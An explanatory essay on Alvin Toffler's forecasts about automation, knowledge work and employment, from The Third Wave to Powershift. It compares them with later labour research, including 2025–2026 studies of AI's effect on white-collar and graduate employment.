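# Alvin Toffler on automation, knowledge work and the future of employment

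## Who was Toffler, and what did he mean by the Third Wave?

Alvin Toffler (1928–2016) was an American journalist who became one of the world's best-known futurists, writers who try to work out where present changes are leading. With his wife, Heidi Toffler (1929–2019), he argued that computers would do away with most routine work in factories and offices, that knowledge would become the main factor of production, and that workers would have to keep relearning their trades. He made this argument in *The Third Wave* (1980), *Powershift* (1990) and *Revolutionary Wealth* (2006). Only the last lists Heidi as co-author, but Toffler described all three as joint work.

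### From the shop floor to Fortune

The Tofflers worked in factories before they wrote about the future of work. They met in New York in 1948, when Alvin was studying English at New York University, and then moved to Cleveland, then a centre of American industry. They married there in April 1950 and took production jobs in separate factories, according to the New York Times obituary quoted by KIOS (2016), a public radio station. He learned to weld and repair machinery. She worked on the line in an aluminium foundry. She also became a shop steward for the United Auto Workers, representing workers on the factory floor, according to *The Toffler Legacy*, a history by Toffler Associates, the consulting firm that the couple helped to found in 1996.

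Accounts differ on why two graduates would do this for about five years. Toffler liked to say that he wanted something to write about, as Steinbeck had when he picked grapes and Jack London had when he went to sea. According to an October 1995 profile in The New Republic, the Tofflers were Marxists who went to Ohio to organize workers. The profile's writer concluded from Toffler's hints that he had either belonged to the Communist Party or worked very closely with it. Toffler dodged the question by asking, "Are you from the FBI?" He said he would have quit after two years, but felt bound to stand by his organizing friends during the McCarthy-era hunt for communists.

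Toffler's time in the factory led him to give up Marxism. Marx had expected workers under capitalism to sink into misery, but Toffler saw that the people around him were not. He told The New Republic that he had to give up either the theory or reality. He also dropped the view, shared by Marxists and many liberals, that the big urban factory was the model for the rest of society. He still saw history as a series of stages, each with its own way of producing things.

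He then wrote about labour for a union-backed newspaper, reported from Washington, and in 1959 joined the business magazine Fortune as its labour columnist. In the 1960s he took commissions from the companies building the new machines. IBM paid him to study what computers would do to organizations, and Xerox had him write about its research laboratory. In a report for AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone system, he advised the company to break itself up, more than a decade before the government forced it to. The New Republic credits these studies with anticipating the problem of technological unemployment by decades. So by the time he wrote his first big book, he had seen automation from the side of both the workers and the companies selling the equipment.

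Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) was a bestseller about the disorientation caused by too much change in too short a time. *The Third Wave* and *Powershift* completed a trilogy. In a review of *Powershift*, Spinuzzi (2010) reports Toffler's own description of the three books, in which the first deals with the process of change, the second with its directions and the third with who controls it.

*The Third Wave* (1980) argued that computers were remaking both the factory and the office, so that fewer people would handle goods and more would handle information. *Powershift* added the idea of a "super-symbolic economy", which creates wealth mainly by handling data, ideas and symbols, and where a jobless person's chances depend chiefly on access to knowledge. *Revolutionary Wealth* returned to the "prosumers" of *The Third Wave*, people who make things for their own use or to share, and argued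 that their unpaid work adds considerable value to the money economy. It also described "third jobs", which the bookseller Powell's summarises as work people do unwittingly and without pay for big corporations. While promoting the book, Toffler said in ThinkAdvisor's *Innovation Nation* (2006) that most jobs would come to depend on creating or manipulating intangibles.

### Three waves at once

Toffler used the word "wave" for both a great change in how people live and the civilization that results. The First Wave was agriculture, whose era he dated from about 8000 BC to sometime between 1650 and 1750. He described a world of villages where land was the basis of the economy and each community produced most of what it needed. The Second Wave was industry, which moved production from the home to the factory and made identical goods by the million. Employers could replace almost any worker with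 another. The Third Wave was the civilization forming as he wrote, around computers, electronics and information.

Toffler dated the Third Wave's arrival in the United States to the decade that began about 1955, mainly because white-collar and service workers then outnumbered blue-collar workers for the first time. The same decade brought the wide use of computers, commercial jet travel and the birth control pill. Agriculture had taken thousands of years to spread and industry about three hundred, but he thought the new change would probably be complete in a few decades.

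Toffler chose the image of waves because waves overlap. Each change spreads at its own speed, and the next begins before the last has finished. By his account, in 1980 agriculture had reached all but a few small tribal populations, many farming countries were still racing to build steel mills and textile plants, and the rich countries were already moving beyond industry. A single country could therefore be going through two or even three waves at the same time.

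For work, this means that old jobs survive beside new ones, often for a long time. Toffler expected conventional factories to keep making cigarettes, light bulbs, bricks and spark plugs. He thought much of the routine manufacturing would move to poorer countries (he named Algeria, Mexico and Thailand), but that rich countries could not give up making things and would go on manufacturing key goods with fewer people. He called the idea that they could live off services alone "highly oversimplified". In the United States, about 20 million workers already made goods for a population of some 220 million, while another 65 million provided services or, in his phrase, manipulated symbols.

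The overlap between waves makes the theory more believable but also harder to refute. A new assembly plant in Mexico counts as the Second Wave still spreading, a new software firm counts as the Third Wave arriving, and it is hard to think of a workplace that would count against the scheme. Toffler conceded that one could chop the past into "12 or 38 or 157 pieces", but defended using three, arguing that finer divisions would hide the large ones. That is a fair defence, but the classification cannot be used to predict how fast one kind of work will replace another, which is most of what matters to someone choosing a trade.

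Toffler also replaced class with the waves in his politics. He saw the main conflict as between people with a stake in the old industries and people with a stake in the new, rather than between Marx's owners and workers. He told The New Republic that the Third Wave side would include "everybody from Bill Gates to a receptionist at Microsoft". But people in the same industry can receive very different shares of its proceeds, and the magazine's profile of him gives a good counter-example. A programmer who works from home and a telemarketer who answers product queries from home are both products of the Third Wave, but the telemarketer has about as much power as a textile pieceworker of the early industrial revolution.

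### De-massification

The change in production that Toffler cared about most was one he called de-massification. Second Wave manufacturing relied on making millions of copies of one standard product, and he expected the Third Wave to shift to short runs of partly or wholly customized goods. He saw a similar change in the media, where a few mass audiences were breaking up into many small ones.

In a conventional factory, much of the cost lies in setting up, which includes cutting the pattern, adjusting the machines and training people in the sequence of motions. A long production run spreads that cost over many units, so a mass-produced shirt costs less than one from a tailor. If a computer can reset the machine between items, setup costs fall and long runs lose their advantage. Toffler's example was a computer-guided laser cutter for clothing. The older method stacked layers of cloth and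 cut many identical pieces at once with an electric knife. The laser cut one garment at a time and, by his account, did it faster and more cheaply. He looked forward to customers sending in their own measurements by telephone or video camera.

Most of his evidence came from advanced plants. A Western Electric factory in northern Illinois made more than four hundred kinds of circuit pack, in runs ranging from two thousand a month down to two. At Hewlett-Packard's plant in Colorado Springs, which he visited, runs of fifty to one hundred units were common. He also cited an analysis of Pentagon purchases, which found that 78 percent of the $9.1 billion spent on goods that could be counted went on items made in lots of under a hundred. This last figure measures spending, and one fighter jet costs as much as a great many helmets, so it makes short runs seem more common than a count of items would.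 Electronics and aerospace were also the industries where one would expect to find short runs first.

Western Electric was the clearest example of what de-massification did to jobs. When its Illinois plant switched from electromechanical to electronic telephone equipment, the ratio of production workers to white-collar and technical staff went from 3:1 to 1:1. At Hewlett-Packard, 40 percent of the 1,700 employees were engineers, programmers, technicians, clerks or managers. Toffler admired the quiet, the potted plants and the flexible hours there, and imagined showing the place to the people he had once worked with in a foundry. But he did not think they would consider it a workers' paradise. They would want to know about the pay, the grievance procedure and whether the exotic new materials were safe.

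Toffler expected that one result would be the return of much factory and office work to the home, where most work had been done before industrialization. He called this the "electronic cottage". Using figures from a Hewlett-Packard manager, he estimated that 35 to 50 percent of the Colorado workforce could already do most of their work at home if they had the equipment. He listed objections, such as children getting in the way and the need for face-to-face trust, and presented the shift as possible rather than certain.

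De-massification has fared worst as a prediction about the size of firms. The Los Angeles Times' obituary, *Alvin Toffler, author of 1970 bestseller 'Future Shock,' dies at 87* (2016), recalled his view that the future would favour small enterprise and contrasted it with a world of technology giants. The New Republic had made the point two decades earlier. Toffler was right that individual companies were breaking up their operations, spinning off divisions and sending work elsewhere, but control of capital was becoming more concentrated, even in computing. Products can become more varied while fewer companies sell them, and Toffler tended to treat variety in products as a sign of variety in companies.

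### What he owed to Bell and Drucker

Much of this was not new in 1980. Daniel Bell, a sociologist at Harvard, had published *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* in 1973. AEI's *The Arrival of Post-Industrial Society* describes the book's central idea as a society organized around knowledge and services instead of labour and manufacturing. Bell popularized the word "post-industrial" but did not coin it. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found that even Bell's book summed up ideas that other writers, and Bell himself in fifteen years of essays, had already made familiar.

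Bell also argued before Toffler that knowledge drives the economy, and he stated the claim more exactly. In *Welcome to the post-industrial society* (1976), he granted that every society had depended on knowledge, but said that innovation now came increasingly from codified theory, such as that of physics or chemistry, and less from inventors' lucky finds. Toffler's notion of knowledge was much looser. In a passage of *Powershift* that The Marginalian (2012) reprints, he includes unspoken assumptions, values, imagination and intuition. This looser notion covers more kinds of worker, including nurses and sales managers as well as chemists, but it is harder to measure.

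The management writer Peter Drucker had been using the term "knowledge worker" since about 1959, so he had the idea of a workforce paid for what it knows before Toffler did. The New Republic also credits Drucker with stating most clearly the problem that follows, which is how to prevent a gap between knowledge workers and the service workers who clean, cook and care for people.

Toffler acknowledged his debt to Bell, naming him on the first page of his opening chapter. He complained that "post-industrial" and its rivals, including his own earlier term "super-industrial", either focused on a single factor or implied that the new society would arrive without conflict. His more substantial disagreement was about office work. Sociologists took the growth of white-collar work as proof that industrial society was over, and Bell's categories placed office workers in the new society. Toffler answered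 that most offices were run like factories, with the work cut into small, dull, repetitive pieces, and that the typists and clerks who did it, mostly women and mostly not unionized, were "the industrial work force of the office". He therefore saw the growth of office work as the last surge of the Second Wave, and expected the real break to come when automation reached clerical workers, who were next in line.

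Toffler traced the wave metaphor to the sociologist Norbert Elias and to nineteenth-century writers on the American frontier, and took credit only for applying it to the present. The ideas most plausibly his own are de-massification, the electronic cottage and the prosumer.

### Readers in Beijing and Washington

The Tofflers lectured in China in January 1983. In the 2006 strategy+business interview *Alvin Toffler*, Toffler recalled that a publisher there soon printed 3,000 copies of *The Third Wave* for senior Communist Party officials only. Critics attacked the book as "spiritual pollution" and it came off the shelves, but in October 1983 Zhao Ziyang, the premier, told policymakers to study it. Toffler spoke of millions of copies, though up to one million between 1983 and 1988 is a safer figure. Zhao was drawn to the suggestion that a poor country might skip part of the industrial stage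 and go straight to advanced technology. An article in The New Republic called this hope unfounded, since the Asian countries that had reached the Third Wave had got there through manufacturing.

Toffler's patron in the United States was Newt Gingrich, the Republican who became Speaker of the House after the November 1994 elections. As a young college instructor in 1971, Gingrich travelled to Chicago to hear Toffler speak. As Speaker, he put the Tofflers back on the bestseller lists with his introduction to their short anthology *Creating a New Civilization*. Their association with Gingrich misled many people about their politics, which The New Republic judged to be as close to Al Gore's as to the Republican leadership's.

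### "Not an objective forecast"

In the introduction to *The Third Wave*, Toffler wrote that the book "is not an objective forecast" and made no claim to scientific proof. He said that nobody can know the future, and that when he wrote that something "will" happen, he trusted readers to discount for uncertainty, because a page full of reservations would be unreadable. He also held that social forecasts always involve values, however much computerized data goes into them. He kept to this view later in life, and the journalist Tom Clifford recalls in *The futurist who predicted China's wealth* (2016) that Toffler told him, "Futurists never predict."

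It would be unfair to treat every "will" in the book as a firm prediction and mark it right or wrong, or to hold Toffler to dates, which he seldom gave. He told strategy+business that timing was the hardest thing to forecast, and gave an example of his own mistake. *Future Shock* had said that scientists would clone humans by 1985, a date he took from a Nobel Prize-winning biologist. In the same interview, he joked that futurists have a magic button and can follow any failed forecast with the word "yet".

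But as the joke suggests, a forecast with no date can never be proved wrong. Toffler was also less modest two pages before the disclaimer, where he wrote that the book shows "clearly and, I think, indisputably" that the new civilization can be made saner and more democratic than any before it. Governments and companies did not treat his work as a set of musings, and he did not ask them to. It therefore seems reasonable to judge him on the direction of each change and the mechanism he gave for it: whether cheap computing shortened production runs, whether clerical work changed as factory work had, and whether the people displaced found something else to do. He also committed himself to an overall pace, if only "a few decades", and forty-six years have now passed.

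## Did Toffler expect automation to cause mass unemployment?

Toffler expected automation to eliminate much factory and office work, but he did not forecast mass unemployment. In *The Third Wave* he asked where new jobs would come from if manufacturing and office work shrank at the same time, and answered, "Nobody knows." He was much more certain about what would happen to particular kinds of work.

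### The factory in Colorado Springs

Toffler admired the quiet and flexible hours at a Hewlett-Packard plant that made about $100 million worth of electronic equipment a year, including oscilloscopes and cathode-ray tubes for medical monitors. Clerks, assemblers, inspectors and the plant manager shared one large open space. The plant was reputed to be one of the most advanced in the world, but the manufacturing manager told Toffler that about 1,000 employees still worked in production, so more people there made things than handled information.

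Toffler compared the plant with national figures, writing that only 9 percent of Americans manufactured goods for all the rest. That percentage makes factory work look rarer than it was, because it is a share of the whole population, including children and retired people. Factories still employed nearly a quarter of the 85 million workers he counted.

He expected that share to keep falling, and his account of product design suggests one reason. Electronics let engineers replace many parts with a few. Canon's AE-1 camera had 300 fewer parts than the model before it, and one Texas Instruments chip replaced 175 of them. A Panasonic television had half as many parts as a set made ten years earlier. Toffler presented this as a change in how companies made things and drew no conclusion from it about jobs. But nobody has to make, fit or inspect a part that the designer has left out, so a factory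 can need less assembly work even if it installs no robots.

### Five steps in a business letter

In the 1960s and 1970s, growth in office and service jobs had made up for the decline in factory work. Toffler expected offices to automate next, mainly because they had become so expensive. In many companies they accounted for 40 or 50 percent of all costs, and some experts put the full cost of a single business letter as high as $14 to $18. The average factory worker had about $25,000 worth of technology, while the office worker had $500 or $1,000 worth of old typewriters and adding machines. Office productivity had risen only 4 percent in a decade, and the cost of each computer operation had fallen 100,000-fold in fifteen years. Some of these figures came from people with something to sell (the equipment comparison was a Xerox salesman's), but the general point that clerical labour was getting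 more expensive and computing much cheaper didn't depend on the exact numbers.

Toffler used the business letter to show how the work would change. To send one for an executive, a secretary took dictation, corrected the draft, made a copy, sent the original and filed the duplicate. These five steps had to be done in order, and some letters had to be retyped several times. On a word processor, the typist corrected the text on a screen without retyping the page. If the machine was connected to other machines and to the telephone network, the typist could also send and store the letter almost at once, which reduced the five steps to nearly one. The same equipment threatened work outside the office, since bills, receipts, bank statements and similar papers made up 35 percent of domestic mail in the United States.

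About 250,000 word processors were already in use in American offices. Toffler had bought a small computer and written the second half of *The Third Wave* on it. When he told a word-processing convention that he typed his own drafts and that his secretary could hardly get near the machine, the audience cheered. Many in the trade hoped that executives would do their own typing and secretaries would move up to better work. Toffler expected executives to resist, and thought that speech recognition would soon make typing obsolete anyway. Typists did disappear, as he expected, but because most managers learned to type, long before dictation software was good enough to do it for them.

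In 1980, some people feared that this would eliminate millions of secretarial jobs. Randy Goldfield, of the consulting firm Booz Allen & Hamilton, thought secretaries would become "para-principals" who shared in professional work and decisions. Toffler thought it more likely that white-collar workers would split into those who moved up to more responsible jobs and those who moved "down—and eventually out". He did not estimate how many would go each way.

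Typing has since almost disappeared as a separate occupation in the United States. There are fewer secretaries, and many of those who remain have wider duties and the title of administrative assistant, which is roughly what Goldfield hoped for. Economists have also found a broader pattern that fits part of Toffler's forecast. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules, such as routine record-keeping, and make people more productive at tasks that need judgement or persuasion. A few years later Maarten Goos and Alan Manning found that Britain had gained well-paid professional and managerial jobs and badly paid service jobs, but lost clerical and skilled factory jobs in the middle of the pay scale. They called this job polarization. Other researchers found much the same in the United States.

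So "down" has proved more accurate than "out", at least for the workforce as a whole. Toffler saw that routine office work would shrink, but in this forecast he said little about the low-paid service jobs that would grow at the same time. The research also compares the mix of jobs at different dates rather than following individual typists, and part of the change comes from young people who never take a clerical job.

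### "Nobody knows"

Toffler had good reason to be cautious about forecasting total employment. When automation arrived in the late 1950s and early 1960s, economists and trade unionists in many countries forecast mass unemployment, but employment grew. He did not take this as proof that it would always grow. Services and offices had made up for the lost jobs the first time, and now the offices were about to automate too.

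As evidence, he cited a comparison of seven countries between 1963 and 1973. Japan invested the most in new technology, as a share of the value its industry added, and also had the fastest growth in employment. Britain invested the least and lost the most jobs. The United States was roughly like Japan, with investment and jobs both rising, while Sweden, France, West Germany and Italy each followed a different pattern. He quoted the Financial Times, which had found an "almost complete lack of correlation" between investment in automation and employment in manufacturing. Toffler concluded that "employment is the net result of many converging policies", and that it was naive to blame the computer alone for pressure on jobs.

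He made the same argument years later in an interview with Dirk Dusharme of the magazine Quality Digest. In the early 1970s, he said, Japanese factories had better technology than American ones, yet Japan had less unemployment. Britain was well behind both in technology and had the highest unemployment. He concluded that employment was "not one-to-one related to technology", and that social and economic policy might matter more. Heidi Toffler added an example of how a country can automate and still keep jobs it could do without. When managers at a Nissan plant showed the couple robots that worked 24 hours a day without coffee breaks, Japanese department stores were still paying women to open the doors.

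The comparison is evidence against the idea that a country which automates must lose jobs overall. It is much weaker evidence that automation is harmless, or even that it matters less than policy. It covers only seven countries, and a strong economy may have led to automation rather than the other way around, since companies buy new machines when business is good. Japan's economy was growing very fast in those years, which would have raised both investment and employment. Also, if Japanese factories automated first and took export orders from British ones, automation helped to create jobs in Japan and destroy them in Britain, and not every country could have achieved Japan's result at once.

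National totals also hide what happens within an occupation. If a country loses 100,000 typists' jobs and gains 120,000 hospital jobs, total employment rises, but a 55-year-old typist who cannot become a nurse is still out of work. Toffler knew this, because he had just forecast that some office workers would move down and out. When Dusharme asked whether technology made a certain amount of downsizing inevitable, Toffler said, "Yes, sure." The seven-nation figures are not evidence for or against his forecast about office workers. They cover factories in a period before the word processor was common, when offices were still hiring, so they don't show what would happen when factories and offices shrank together, which was his own question.

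### Work that customers do for nothing

Machines can also eliminate paid jobs by letting customers do the work. In 1980 Toffler expected buyers to send their specifications directly to a manufacturer's computers, eventually making it hard to tell consumers from producers. This was part of his case for the rise of the prosumer.

By the time of *Revolutionary Wealth*, Toffler had more familiar examples. He told strategy+business in 2006 that people used to take their film to a drugstore, which sent it to Kodak in Rochester, New York, to be made into prints. Digital cameras let people do all of this themselves, and the market for developing film was disappearing. His interviewer suggested the cash machine as another example, since customers do part of a bank teller's job, and Toffler agreed. Executives who type their own letters also do work that others once did for them, but they are paid a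 salary.

The cash machine shifts some of the teller's work to the customer, while the digital camera mostly eliminates the work, because there is no longer any film to develop. Toffler grouped them together because both move an activity out of the money economy. The difference hardly matters to someone who used to work in a photo lab, but it affects how much unpaid work customers have taken on.

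Toffler was optimistic about prosuming. He pointed out that millions of people had learned to use personal computers from friends and volunteers, without paying for lessons, and that employers gained from the skills. He called this a "free lunch" for the money economy. Prosuming creates real value, but it doesn't provide an income, and a person who loses a job to self-service may gain no more from it than any other customer. When an activity returns to the money economy, the old jobs don't always return. Toffler's example of such a return was recorded music, which the file-sharing service Napster had made free and Apple's iTunes, which needed no record-shop assistants, had turned into a business again.

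Unemployment figures are a poor guide to how much paid work self-service has replaced. If a photo lab closes and its workers find other jobs, the figures may not change, although households now do something that companies used to charge for. If the workers stay unemployed, the figures include them but don't show that self-service was the cause. Toffler argued that economists should try to measure unpaid production, at least roughly, though he admitted that he was no expert on how to do it. In the interview he gave no estimate of how many jobs had been lost to self-service.

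### From Rifkin's forecast to the figures for 2026

Other writers estimated how many jobs automation might eliminate. In a 1995 Mother Jones article, recorded in Elon University's database of predictions, the American writer Jeremy Rifkin warned that automation could displace up to 90 million of the 124 million workers in the US labour force. He listed factory workers, secretaries, receptionists, bank tellers, telephone operators, librarians and middle managers among the occupations headed for "virtual extinction".

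Rifkin's list overlaps with the jobs that worried Toffler, but Rifkin concluded that the whole economy was threatened, which Toffler did not. A count of vulnerable jobs leaves out the jobs that will appear in the meantime and the possibility that an occupation will change without vanishing. Rifkin called the 90 million jobs "potentially vulnerable", which is not quite a forecast of losses, and he gave no date. Of the occupations on his list, telephone operators have nearly disappeared, but librarians and middle managers have not.

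According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), 163.6 million Americans had jobs in November 2026, nearly twice the 85 million workers in Toffler's count and almost 40 million more than the whole labour force in Rifkin's. The population has also grown since they wrote, but more slowly than employment. Whatever their effect on particular occupations between 1980 and 2026, computers did not cause the mass unemployment that people had feared since the 1950s.

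The latest unemployment rate is less reassuring than it looks. It fell from 4.5 percent to 4.0 percent in the year to November 2026, and the number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000. But the number of people with jobs also fell, by about 120,000. Unemployment went down because the labour force shrank by a million, as Rainey (2026) points out in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. People may have left the labour force to retire or study, because they were ill, or because they had given up on finding a job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only 328,000 "discouraged" workers, who want a job but believe there is none for them, although it leaves out anyone who has not looked for work in the past year. Economists disagreed about how to interpret the report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong" and argued that employers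 had few idle people left to hire.

White-collar employment looks weaker than total employment. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published in November 2026 by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with the 33.4 million expected from the 2005 to 2019 trend. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Companies had mostly not laid these people off. The researchers wrote that "they're not being hired in the first place."

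The figure of 1.5 million is the gap between employment and its pre-pandemic trend, so it depends on how long that trend would have continued. The fall of 700,000 does not depend on a trend, but its cause is uncertain. The researchers named high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes besides AI, and the timing supports them. An earlier summary, the Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026), dates the start of the decline in finance, information and business services to late 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and few companies could have reorganized their offices around it within weeks. AI may have prolonged a slump that it did not start. RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. The Rockefeller Foundation (2026) describes it as an organization set up in June 2026 to help workers through the change to an AI economy, with AI and technology companies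 among the participants. The researchers' caution about AI is more persuasive because a bolder claim would have suited the organization's purpose.

Several studies have found little or no effect of AI on employment. In 2025 researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution sorted jobs by AI exposure, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks current AI could do or speed up. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the share of workers in highly exposed jobs should have fallen. The researchers wrote for Brookings that this share had stayed steady for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but Fortune (2025) notes that most of the shifts were already under way in 2021. The Budget Lab repeated the analysis in October 2026 and again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according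 to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Any effect of AI on unemployment should show up early among new graduates, because they all look for work at once. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) compares their unemployment in the summer of 2026 with that of earlier summers, older graduates and young people without degrees. It finds no significant rise, even after counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

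Other researchers do find losses among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, report a 16 percent relative fall in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports lower initial employment and earnings among graduates in the most exposed subjects.

These results conflict less than they appear to. When a company stops hiring but keeps its existing staff, its workforce shrinks only as people leave, so the share of all workers in exposed jobs can stay steady for years while applicants find it harder to get hired. The Yale measure, somewhat like Toffler's seven-nation comparison, is therefore good evidence against a general collapse but poor evidence about a particular group. This does not explain Fairlie and Wu's finding, however, because they looked directly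 at people who had just entered the job market. Some of the difference may arise because graduates who take worse jobs than they expected are not unemployed.

AI may also be affecting pay before it affects the number of jobs. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using records of how people used Anthropic's Claude models. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in the occupations that used AI most, with no detectable change in employment. The effect was largest among low-paid workers and absent among top earners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse: employers adjusted mainly by changing how many people they employed, and much less by changing pay. They used individual payroll records, which, unlike occupation averages, can separate a young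 programmer from an experienced one. Neither result amounts to mass unemployment, but slower wage growth among low-paid workers would be a loss that Toffler's question about the number of jobs does not cover.

Forecasters still expect office support to be among the kinds of work that shrink most over the next ten years. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consulting firm McKinsey, estimates that the American economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, but about 11 million people in declining occupations may have to find a different kind of work. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending partly on how fast companies adopt the technology. More than 70 percent of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, mainly in office and administrative support, retail and transport.

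## Why did he put knowledge at the centre, and who are the cognitariat?

Toffler put knowledge at the centre of the economy because he thought it let a company use less of everything else. He made this argument in "The Ultimate Substitute", a chapter of *Powershift*. From it he concluded that people paid for what they know would have more power over their employers than factory workers had, and that governments would find it harder to get the unemployed back to work.

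### The ultimate substitute

The simplest case is raw materials. Toffler and Toffler (1995), in *Creating a New Civilization*, wrote that companies ship bauxite, nickel and copper around the world only because they don't know how to make substitutes from local materials. Knowledge can also replace labour, as when a computer resets a machine that a fitter used to adjust by hand. It saves time, since a company that learns at once what its customers have bought can restock without waiting for a monthly report. It also saves capital. A shop that can cut its stock from sixty days' worth to twenty because its sales records have improved frees two-thirds of the money tied up in that stock. According to extracts in Educational Psychology Interactive's *Major Social Trends Described by Toffler and Toffler (1994)*, new technology was also reducing the capital needed to make dishwashers, stoves and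 vacuum cleaners.

Spinuzzi notes that Toffler considered knowledge unlimited and usable by many people at once. Economists call the second property non-rivalry. Any number of refineries can use the same refining method, for example, though only one can process a given barrel of oil. Toffler reasoned that an input that replaces the others and never runs out must become the most important, and the Tofflers called knowledge "the central resource" of the Third Wave economy. Peter Drucker went further in a 1993 Wilson Quarterly essay, writing that knowledge was fast becoming "the one factor of production".

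The argument works better for a single product than for the world economy. An optical fibre carries far more calls than a copper wire, but cheaper products sell in larger numbers. The world now mines more than twice as much copper as in 1990 and roughly four times as much bauxite. The claim is also hard to test because the Tofflers define knowledge loosely enough to include culture and values, which every economy has always had.

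In October 1990, shortly before *Powershift* came out, the American economist Paul Romer published *Endogenous Technological Change*, a mathematical model of growth that also depends on non-rivalry. Suppose a company's output is F(A, X), where A is the stock of designs it uses and X stands for its workers, machines and buildings. The company can double its output by building an identical plant and hiring an identical workforce to use the same designs, so F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). But if it pays the full value of what each worker and machine adds, it has no revenue left to pay for the designs. Romer concluded that people would invest in new designs only if they could charge more than the cost of production, for instance because they held a patent.

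In his model, the number of new designs each year is δHA, where H is the human capital employed in research, A is the existing stock of designs and δ is a constant. Because every researcher can draw on all earlier designs, growth does not have to slow as the stock gets larger.

Romer also distinguished designs from skills, both of which Toffler counted as knowledge. A design is non-rival, but a person's skill is rival, because an engineer can only be in one place at a time. The engineer earns a salary for the skill, and whoever owns the design earns the profit on it. Toffler's broader definition made it easy to move from the claim that knowledge creates most wealth to the claim that knowledge workers would gain power, without asking who would own the knowledge.

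### From proletariat to cognitariat

Toffler called the new class the "cognitariat", a word that The New Republic found awkward. It probably first appeared in *Previews and Premises* (1983), a book of interviews with him and the only work of his in the reference list of *The Cognitariat* (Miller and Ahluwalia, 2012). Miller says elsewhere, in LibreTexts' *Cogenitariat*, that Toffler introduced the word at the same time as "prosumer", which would mean 1980. But *The Third Wave*, published that year, has no index entry for "cognitariat" and calls routine office staff "white-collar proletarians". By 1990 Toffler was using the new word for the class that would succeed the proletariat. Castagna, in *Executive Book Report*, quotes *Powershift* as saying that the new economy moves "beyond the proletariat to a new 'cognitariat.'"

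Toffler's cognitariat is a very broad class. He told Dusharme that knowledge workers included physicists and rocket scientists, but also people in services who "know how to organize" or have psychological and human skills. In *Powershift* he argued that all work now involved some knowledge work, so the class has no clear boundary. Miller uses the word more narrowly, for educated people in insecure cultural jobs who go from one internship or short contract to another. His picture is much gloomier than Toffler's. On Miller's reading, Toffler welcomed the cognitariat because employers could not own the means of production that its members carried in their heads.

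Toffler argued that the cognitariat had bargaining power because they were hard to replace. If an assembly-line worker dropped dead, he told Dusharme, the company would "plug in another worker in three minutes flat". A specialist takes longer to find and train, and has to fit into a team whose members trust one another. To take invented figures, suppose it costs a company $500 to replace a packer and $60,000 to replace an engineer. A packer who demands an extra $5,000 a year will probably lose the job, but if an engineer makes the same demand, the company may well find it cheaper to pay than to hire a replacement. Heidi Toffler said that companies in Silicon Valley had laid off some of their best people, tried to get them back and failed.

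But a specialist can also have few other employers to go to. Someone who understands one company's billing system has bargaining power while the company depends on it, but very little once the company buys a new one. Factory workers had power too when they acted together. A car company could replace one assembler in three minutes but not ten thousand on strike, as Heidi Toffler, a former shop steward, must have known. The Tofflers thought that unions would have to be transformed or give way to new organizations, and would have to support home working, flexible hours and job-sharing. American unions have since lost much of their membership without winning a comparable position among knowledge workers. Toffler's argument did fit the 1980s and 1990s in one respect, because the pay of American college graduates pulled well ahead of that of people who had only finished high school.

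### A million jobs for a million jobless

The Tofflers argued that unemployment had become harder to cure because workers were no longer interchangeable, so the unemployed could not easily move from one job to another. In an industrial economy with a million people out of work, they wrote, a government could in principle spend enough to create a million jobs. The unemployed could fill them because the jobs took so little skill that almost anyone could learn them in under an hour. In the super-symbolic economy, this was "less true".

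The table uses invented numbers to show the difference. In it, government spending creates a million jobs for a million unemployed people, but the jobs do not suit the people.

| Kind of work | New jobs | Unemployed people able to do it | Jobs filled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software | 300,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Health care | 300,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| General labour | 400,000 | 850,000 | 400,000 |
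| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 550,000 |

In this example, 450,000 workers remain unemployed while 450,000 jobs stay vacant, which economists call a skills mismatch. If the workers were interchangeable, all million would find jobs. Training 250,000 of the unemployed for software and 200,000 for health care would fill every job without further stimulus. Toffler and Toffler therefore argued that, to reduce unemployment, governments should rely less on handing out money and more on spreading knowledge. They also called decent public assistance in the meantime "necessary and morally right".

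Despite the mismatch, stimulus can still reduce unemployment if some of the new jobs are open to anyone, though at a higher cost than before. Suppose, using the same numbers, that the government creates twice as many jobs in the same proportions. General labour now has 800,000 jobs, and 950,000 of the million people find work. But more than a million skilled jobs go unfilled, and inflation probably follows as employers bid against one another for the few programmers.

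Toffler and Toffler also objected to stimulus because an American who spent the extra money on a television set might be sending the money to Japan, Korea or Malaysia. This was true of television sets, but most of what Americans buy, including housing, medical care and restaurant meals, comes from workers in the United States.

The theory also exaggerates how interchangeable industrial workers were. Factories needed toolmakers and electricians, and Toffler himself had learned to weld. Better evidence for the theory is that American manufacturing employment was about the same in 1988 as in 1968, although many of the workers laid off in between had not returned to their old jobs. Educational Psychology Interactive quotes the Tofflers' explanation that companies now needed "a radically different kind of workforce".

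This account of unemployment fits Toffler's view that technology alone does not determine how many people have jobs. Two countries could install the same machines and have different unemployment rates if only one had trained people for the new work.

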